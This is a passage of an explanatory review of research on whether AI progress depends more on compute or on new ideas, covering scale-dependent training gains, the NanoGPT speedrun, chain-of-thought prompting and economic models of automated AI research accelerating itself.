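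The experiments also leave out much of what Millidge considers most important. Gundlach and colleagues ran no tests of data quality. They allowed for a threefold gain from better data, based on the differences among most older web datasets, but one study they cite claims a tenfold gain for a newer collection. Their work also covers only loss in pretraining (the main training run), so it omits the post-training that taught models to reason at length.

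Forethought suspects that this kind of post-training also depends on scale, because a model too small to succeed even occasionally produces nothing for reinforcement learning to reward. That is plausible, but nobody has published a curve relating the benefit to compute, like the one Gundlach and colleagues published for the transformer.

### Other gains that change with scale

The constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts now looks too low. *Towards Greater Leverage*, a 2025 study based on more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage over ordinary transformers grows as a power of total compute. Its formula predicted a gain of over sevenfold for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which a training run confirmed. If this is right, scale-dependent changes would account for even more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Their example of zero growth would also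 no longer hold, because efficiency would rise with compute even when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Data filtering, by contrast, may help less as compute grows. Good data is scarce, and a model learns less from it with each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studies models trained on captioned images from the web, examines whether a developer with a fixed compute budget should train for six passes on the best data or for two passes on a pool three times as large that includes worse data. A larger budget favours a looser filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that language models trained on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, can do best with no filter when compute is plentiful and text is limited.

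Some of the gains from better data in small models may therefore shrink in large ones. This weakens the evidence from GPT-2-sized comparisons that better data matters, though less so for companies that can buy or generate more good text instead of repeating what they have.

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort innovations into compute-independent and compute-dependent, their terms for scale-invariant and scale-dependent. From published results, they estimated gains of 20-fold to 50-fold for the transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they studied gave gains of 1.7-fold or less, except for FlashAttention, which makes training two to four times faster on the same chips without reducing the number of operations. They concluded that models would keep improving if compute stopped growing, but that the biggest advances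 tend to need more compute.

They then trained GPT-2-style models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each, adding the innovations to a baseline model. With sparse attention, listed in the table below, the model processes each word using only some of the earlier words.

| Innovation | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
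| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

These results are only weak evidence for Sanderson and colleagues' two groups, though they read them as support. The supposedly compute-independent package lost almost half its benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, and the compute-dependent methods never became helpful. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should give them a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. Two model sizes so close together could not reveal a trend over many orders of magnitude anyway.

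### The GPT-2 speed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, provides a different kind of evidence because its rules keep the scale fixed. Programmers compete to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same web text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. By April 2026, the record had fallen from 45 minutes to under two.

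If progress depended mainly on larger training runs, a contest like this should soon have run out of improvements. Its most striking figure is a 700-fold gain since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, which would be nearly 2.6-fold a year. A July note by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, describes this as a fall in the compute needed. An April note by METR (2026) traces a 707-fold figure to Parker Whitfill, who estimated how much faster training had become on fixed hardware. Part of that speed-up came from lower-precision arithmetic and from moving data around the chip more efficiently, which save time without reducing the number of operations.

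The gain is much smaller when counted in operations. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach each analysed the record and found that efficiency rose about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, which compounds to 27- to 41-fold over seven years. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach notes that this is close to the 1.58-fold a year that his team's experiments imply for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. At first sight, the contest results confirm his account of slow progress at small scale.

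The agreement is partly a coincidence, as Gundlach acknowledges. The experimental rate covers 2012 to 2023 and owes much to the arrival of the transformer, which GPT-2 already used. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both sources cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold total gain, while the contest's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the difference may come from tricks that suit only this contest, but Gundlach thinks his team probably missed some innovations as well.

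The contest fixes the training text, but people who reproduced GPT-2 with newer datasets needed far less text. Gundlach estimates that including this improvement would raise the total gain from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or around 2.2-fold a year. He attributes much of the difference to better use of data, such as not training on the same pages repeatedly, and estimates that data quality alone accounts for a twofold to fourfold gain. These numbers are rough because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2, but they suggest that small models improved at nearly the rate Ho and colleagues found.

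The contest's early records provide little evidence about new ideas, because entrants mostly added known methods to a plain program. METR's April note classifies the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas copied directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas that originated in the contest 1.6-fold.

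Progress after January 2025 is more informative, because by then contestants had already used most of the ideas that were easy to borrow. They cut training time by a further 57% in about 15 months, roughly halving it each year, through dozens of small steps that each saved at most 8%. METR considers most of these contributions original.

Many of the gains carry over to somewhat larger models, and look only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 124 million. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. But at least one, an optimizer called Muon that contestants introduced in the third record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

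METR also interviewed two prolific contestants for its July note. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on attempts that failed. One spent about three days on a list of about 30 ideas, and the one idea that worked cut training time by 3.1%. Across six records, the pair needed about 14 hours of work for each 1% improvement.

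This is some of the most direct evidence available that good ideas can be scarce. There were many candidates, and each test took little compute because the model trains in minutes, yet successes still took days of work. But a developer may need far more compute to find out whether an idea helps at 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Whether large-scale methods are all there is to find

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set out what scale dependence would mean at its most extreme. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms, A, by training compute, T, to get capability C. They consider this alternative:

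C = min(A, T) × T

The smaller of A (algorithms) and T (compute) now limits how much algorithms can help. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If compute stops growing in this model, capability eventually stops growing too, even if researchers keep improving algorithms.

They then suggest another reading of Gundlach's results, in which developers found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If the supply of compute were fixed, researchers would have little reason to look for an algorithm that helps only at a thousand times the available scale, and they couldn't check that it worked. They would look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on what current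 conditions make worthwhile. On this reading, the scarcity of large gains at small scale reflects where developers were looking and doesn't show that such gains are unavailable.

Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as less useful, because such methods may look unimpressive in small tests. Their numbers support this for one of their two cases, the Chinchilla proportions, which gave only about a 1.2-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP. A researcher could easily overlook a gain that small. But the transformer already had a sixfold advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a desktop graphics card can do in a few minutes. Developers probably didn't need enormous compute to notice that the transformer was better, though they did need it to get the full benefit.

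No leading developer has worked for years with a fixed supply of compute, so history can't settle the disagreement. The speedrun is the closest thing to a test, because its rules held the hardware constant for two years. Contestants kept finding improvements throughout, but they borrowed many of the largest from researchers who worked without that limit. Gundlach also found no record-setting improvement that clearly becomes more valuable with scale the way the transformer did.

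## Large gains from prompting and other low-cost methods

A better training method helps only future models, but other methods improve an existing model by changing the text a user gives it or the software around it. Researchers call this elicitation because it gets a model to use abilities it already has. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2022, the technique roughly tripled the scores of several very large models on a test of school arithmetic. The people who first noticed the effect had no large computers of their own.

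### Writing out the steps

A prompt is the text a model receives, and it often contains a few solved examples for the model to imitate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates two ways to write these examples, using a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also gives the working: two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Each prompt ends with a new problem, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answers 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it works out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

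The team, at Google, wrote eight such examples by hand and tried them on models of many sizes. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take several steps:

| Model | Parameters | Correct, answer-only examples | Correct, examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
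| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The previous best score, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 trained on thousands of these problems, with a second trained model to check its solutions. PaLM scored slightly higher with eight written examples in its prompt and no additional training. On problems that need only one step, the method helped little or made results worse.

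Prompting can improve reasoning even without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then used a second prompt to extract the final answer. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test.

Some of their other gains are less impressive than they look. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%. But 12.7% is far below what guessing would give, which suggests that many answers were in the wrong format. When the team reworded the prompt that asks for the answer, the model scored 54.3% without writing steps and 52.3% with them. The arithmetic gains remained after the same change.

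Another method, self-consistency, has a model solve the same problem many times, choosing its words partly at random so that the solutions vary, and takes the most common final answer. This helps because correct solutions tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions per problem and raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%. Kojima and colleagues also added voting to their one-sentence prompt, and the combination raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 70.1% without examples or extra training.

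### Why the steps help

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited calculation before it produces the next word. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that this is partly why models struggled with arithmetic, and gave them a "scratchpad" for intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Each line takes only a small calculation, and the model can read its earlier lines instead of keeping every result internally.

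Models trained on sums of up to eight digits were tested on sums of nine and ten digits. Those without a scratchpad for writing out intermediate steps failed completely on the longer sums, while those with one improved with size. Models that trained with a scratchpad but then had to answer directly gained no significant benefit, so the help came from writing the steps while solving the problem, not just from having seen them in training.

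Writing more also uses more compute per answer, so the extra compute alone might explain the gains. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models write a row of dots as long as the problem's equation before answering. LaMDA scored 6.4%, about the same as with ordinary prompting. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The dots were shorter than a full solution, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that extra compute per answer was of little use until someone found a good way to use it.

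### From text games to research papers

Users of GPT-3 found chain-of-thought prompting before researchers published it. In July 2020, early users, including players of the text adventure game AI Dungeon, noticed that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication. They could get the right answer by setting up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem. *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, a post by the game's developer, describes a more general version that adds a "reason" line between each example's input and output.

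*you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a forum thread that The Atlantic covered in 2026, contains another early example of gains from prompting. Finding prompts that worked took persistence, and one participant wrote that they "almost quit several times."

Researchers had already used written steps, but mostly by training models on them. Wei and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Wang Ling and others with pioneering the use of plain-language explanations to solve mathematical word problems. In late 2021, Nye and colleagues also relied mostly on training, but they tried prompting too. When prompted with four solved examples, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly if it wrote out its steps in a "scratchpad" and 8.8% if it didn't. Wei and colleagues released their paper in January 2022. Self-consistency followed in March and the one-sentence prompt in May.

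About eighteen months passed between the players' discovery and the experiments that made the technique famous. Trying it on GPT-3 during that time required no new training run. For people who already had access to a large model, progress of this kind depended on someone noticing the effect and testing it properly.

### Converting the gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared more than a dozen low-cost methods by their compute-equivalent gain. The team ran no new experiments, so it looked for published cases in which a small model with the method beat a larger one without it. In one such case, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 29.9% with written steps, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9% without them. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the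 larger model used about 9 times as much training compute (540/62). On this one test, eight written examples improved the score more than an extra 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training did.

| Method | Estimated gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
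| Chain of thought | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | No change |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that plans, tests and revises its code | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
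| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | No change |

Most of the estimated gains are above 5 and many are above 20. Extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. The cost per answer varied much more, and some of these methods save on training but make each answer more expensive. That makes sense for a person who wants a few hard problems solved, since one answer costs a tiny fraction of a training run, but a company with millions of users might find it cheaper to train a better model.

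### How far to trust these estimates

The ninefold estimate for chain-of-thought prompting is probably too high, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. A better-balanced model trained with the same compute would have scored higher, so matching the effect of the prompting would have taken less than nine times the compute. The team found much smaller gains when it repeated the calculation with newer models.

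The ratio can also be large because training compute does little for a particular task. If a tenfold increase in compute barely raises the score, even a modest improvement is equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. The team fitted a simple curve to the results for Minerva, a version of PaLM tuned on scientific text, and got a gain of 1,700 on a hard mathematics test, or 1.2 million with majority voting. They considered some of these figures implausible and reported cautious lower bounds instead.

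Most of the gains are narrow as well. The model that learned to use tools became much better at arithmetic but didn't improve significantly at translation, although one of its tools was a translator. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, had a gain of more than 3,900 when people rated its answers but none on many standard language tests. Researchers may also have chosen tests that made their methods look good and more training compute look bad.

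Multiplying the gains from different techniques together is also unreliable. AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, used six techniques that together raised one model's success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%. Davidson and colleagues put the combined gain at about sixfold. Two of the techniques produced most of the improvement, and some of the others had no measurable effect.

Even if these results are greatly overstated, some of the gains are probably real. Low-cost methods sometimes improved a particular skill as much as several times more training compute would have, and people outside the leading companies could develop them. Davidson and colleagues point out that rules covering only large training runs would miss such improvements.

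### The reply from scale

People who think compute is the constraint can point to the smaller models in the GSM8K results. At 8 billion parameters or fewer, writing out steps lowered every score. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, were weak at arithmetic and often failed to reach a usable answer. They concluded that the method needs roughly 100 billion parameters, although in their own results it tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Self-consistency also helped larger models more, adding 3.2 percentage points for a 20-billion-parameter model and 17.9 for the largest PaLM.

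Chain-of-thought prompting is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, like the transformer. Its compute-equivalent gain was below 1 for the smallest PaLM, because it made the model worse, and about 9 for the middle one. It would not have worked on any model available in 2017. On this account, growth in compute made the technique possible, and ordinary users discovered it in the same year that a large enough model appeared.

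This is a persuasive explanation of why the technique arrived when it did, but model size was not the only requirement. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 that they describe as having the same 175 billion parameters. With the same worked examples, the earlier version scored 14.6% on GSM8K and the later one 60.1%. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, scored about half as much as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Differences in training must also have mattered a good deal. A researcher who carefully tested the technique on the GPT-3 of 2020 might therefore have found a much smaller effect than the one that impressed people in 2022.

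### From a prompt to a training method

In 2021, Nye and colleagues suggested that models could learn to use the scratchpad through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers that shrank as the working got longer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024 and rivals reproduced within months, use much the same idea. During training, the model writes many solutions to problems with checkable answers, and the training program makes it more likely to use the approaches that led to correct ones, so users no longer have to ask for the steps.

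Forethought thinks this training probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the past few years. It also takes much more compute than prompting, because the model has to write long solutions repeatedly during training, and its longer answers take more compute to generate afterwards. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT took about 0.2% as much compute as its main training run, but Epoch AI found too little public data to work out how fast post-training compute has grown since.

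The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training is harder to measure than the gain from a prompt. According to Forethought, much of the benefit probably comes from better performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems, and nobody has proposed a clear public way to measure that. The measured gain also depends on everything developers did to the model beforehand, including their choice of data. Several papers that Forethought cites found that small models plateau at a much lower level and don't learn a wide enough range of approaches. This supports its suspicion that reasoning training depends on scale, as the original prompt did.

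The three years between the proposal and o1 are consistent with both views of progress. Developers may have needed stronger models before the method worked well, or they may have needed time to find a version that worked. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What the software around a model adds

Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for instance by splitting a task into parts, storing notes or letting the model run its own code. LATS, the programming agent in the table of estimated gains, explores several possible solutions and returns to the promising ones. GPT-3.5 using LATS beat GPT-4 using only a basic prompt on a programming test, although GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train.

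A compute-equivalent gain cannot be calculated for tasks that a model cannot do without scaffolding, however much compute is used to train it. For example, a model that only produces text cannot operate laboratory equipment, but a 2023 agent built on GPT-4 planned and carried out chemical syntheses by sending commands to a robot.

But these methods could not make up for a weak model. Another 2023 study tested four agents on tasks related to operating independently. They could generally manage the easiest, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

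## Economic models of how compute and researchers combine

Testing a new training method takes researchers to design the experiments and chips to run them, so a developer short of one may want to use more of the other. Economists have adapted models of economic growth to estimate how well each can substitute for the other. Much of this work concerns AI systems that do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them on the chips it already has. But if each of those AI researchers also needs chips for experiments, most of them might have little to do.

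### From research effort to better methods

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the basic model as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the efficiency of a developer's methods, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. K is experiment compute, L is researchers' work, and F combines the two into a single amount of research effort. The constant θ sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a developer needs four times the effort to improve its methods twice as fast. The exponent φ describes how existing methods affect the search for new ones.

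Suppose λ is 1, φ is 0 and a team raises its efficiency from 1 to 2 in the first year. With the same effort it adds another 1 each year, so efficiency reaches 3 and then 4, and annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the team would have to double its effort every year. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and in the model it happens whenever φ is below 1.

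Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that sustaining growth took more and more research effort in every case they studied. By the time of the study, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

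λ and φ determine the return to AI research, r = λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If AI systems do the research, more efficient methods also let the same chips run more AI researchers. Each round of improvement then comes faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high after AI took over all the research, and no other bottleneck slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

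Experiment compute is one possible bottleneck. The calculation assumes that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers, even if their compute for experiments doesn't increase.

### The substitution formula

To relax that assumption, economists usually give F a standard form with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on compute, and ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ gives an elasticity below 1 and makes the inputs complements.

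This example uses equal weights (a = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, which gives an elasticity of 0.83. It sets both inputs to 1 today, so that F is also 1, and ignores duplicated work. If labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or about 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −5 gives 2.8, so progress is 2.8 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, whether through more researchers or better ones, L^ρ shrinks to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and the pace approaches a ceiling of 0.5^−5, or 32 times today's.

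When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.5 × L^0.5. Ten times the labour then gives about 3.2 times the pace, a hundred times the labour gives 10 times the pace, and the pace has no upper limit.

| Elasticity | Pace with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
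| 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Elasticities of substitution between compute and labour from 0.71 to 1 give almost the same result when labour doubles, but very different results when it grows a thousandfold. A company would therefore learn little from ordinary hiring about what millions of AI researchers could do.

Even if progress has no ceiling, it might not accelerate itself. At an elasticity of 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. If labour's weight is one third, the return that matters for a runaway process is a third of r, which brings all their central estimates below 1. An elasticity below 1 makes the requirement much stricter, because progress can then accelerate indefinitely on fixed compute only if φ is above 1.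 In that case, human researchers could have set off the same acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their method relies on the large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can use compute in place of people, the more its compute per employee should rise in response. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% fall in the relative price of compute.

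With compute measured in raw operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. But as models grow, the same number of operations is enough for fewer experiments of a realistic size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The result was −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

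The same behaviour can produce both answers. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold relative to researchers' pay, and a company gives each researcher 400 times as many operations. The elasticity is then 2.6, because 10^2.6 is about 400. But if the company's training runs have also grown 400-fold, each researcher can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs 40 times as much relative to pay. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the company hasn't shifted towards researchers even though they have become much cheaper relative to experiments.

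The choice between the two estimates depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the final training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the answer if raw operations were the right measure. That favours the second estimate, although its data are worse.

None of the companies published a history of its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Any constant fraction would give the same elasticity, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the fraction never changed. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments identical for every company and year, so the data contain no variation in one of the two inputs. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation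 and cancels out of the dependent variable, leaving only the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the one-third figure is itself in doubt.

The first estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating compute prices. Because 0.89 is below 1, it would cap progress, at a little over 300 times the current pace with equal weights. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless call these results qualitatively similar. Cunningham's team, which includes them both, describes the findings as inconclusive.

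### Davidson's doubts about a tight limit

Before these estimates, people who expected compute to hold back AI research had borrowed numbers from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, that elasticity would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, thinks any limit below tenfold is implausible.

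Davidson argues that abundant researchers could save compute in ways a factory can't copy, by running smaller experiments, designing them better, choosing more carefully which ones to run, stopping failures early and optimising every part of the code. A washing-machine factory, for example, has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. Factory studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times.

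I think Davidson's strongest objection is the one to extrapolation. Factory studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Over that range, the formula gives nearly the same output for quite different elasticities, so the studies provide almost no information about a thousandfold increase.

The formula also gives odd results far from present conditions. If today's AI companies had their current staff but an abacus instead of chips, equal weights and an elasticity of 0.83 would imply that unlimited computing power could speed up their research by at most 32 times, which is absurd. Davidson answers that equal weights would be wrong for such a company, because another researcher would be worth almost nothing to it. Equal weights suit a company that badly wants more of both inputs, as AI companies now do.

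Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were well below 1, labour should by now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips would hardly help, yet companies are still desperate for chips. Davidson accepts this as a reason to put the elasticity above 0.83 when compute is counted in operations. He finds it less persuasive when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

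Davidson also points out that a developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments can grow on fixed hardware. This doesn't help if the experiments must stay close to the frontier, because the same algorithms also make the final training run more powerful, and a near-frontier experiment still takes the same fraction of the developer's compute. If researchers can learn from tests at a thousandth of full size, the developer can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain. For the supply to keep growing, researchers would have to learn from tests at smaller and smaller fractions of full size.

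Davidson expects that smaller experiments could sustain algorithmic progress. He notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's total compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because a company that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still devote half of it to 500 tests at a thousandth of full size, just as it could before. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. On the limited data available, they think a runaway process is not possible if experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. That may depend on the idea being tested, since small tests could reveal the transformer's advantage but might have missed the advantage of Chinchilla's ratio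 of model size to training data.

Davidson thinks an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 is most likely, in which case compute would limit a software intelligence explosion only in its later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He also says that the exact elasticity within his range makes little difference early on. But by the formula, the difference is already large for a thousandfold increase in labour, which makes progress 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at 1.

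The formula also ignores limits on how much research can be done in parallel. At an elasticity of 1, it implies that enough researchers could double efficiency in ten minutes, but real experiments have to run one after another and people have to learn from the results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise this ceiling. The usual results hold if these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer or never happens, even when r is above 1.

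### How close AI research is to accelerating itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for F. They ask how much total research effort increases when AI systems become slightly more capable, whatever the reason. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in compute or human labour if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per unit of capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency)

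They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the combined benchmark scale in *Rosetta Stone*. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, or about 7 points when efficiency triples. The condition is therefore met if each additional point makes research more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

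They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI, which is about 9% per point when spread evenly over the 16 points. The team thinks fourfold is very likely too high, and speeding up people's work raises total research effort by less because labour is only one input. On these numbers, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

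That conclusion is fragile. It assumes the gain was spread evenly, which is unlikely because AI systems contributed much more to research in 2026 than in early 2025. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in February 2026, and research inputs triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. However, research inputs may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

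The acceleration might not last even if the condition were met. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems can improve only the second. Reducing that stage's compute use tenfold would cut the total from 100 units to 55, but reducing it to zero would cut the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute used.

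*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI systems can do from the amount of work they get done with a given amount of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI systems only get more work done with the same compute, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If they only learn to do more tasks, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work.

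Tadepalli expresses each kind of improvement as a return that must exceed 1. His central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. In the simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

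This makes a runaway process look less certain than the estimates of r alone suggest, but it doesn't settle the argument about experiments, because Tadepalli's model includes the compute that AI researchers run on but not the compute for experiments. His efficiency figure is barely above 1, so it would fall well below 1 if experiments also needed compute and compute's weight were near the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimate.

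### How to measure the elasticity

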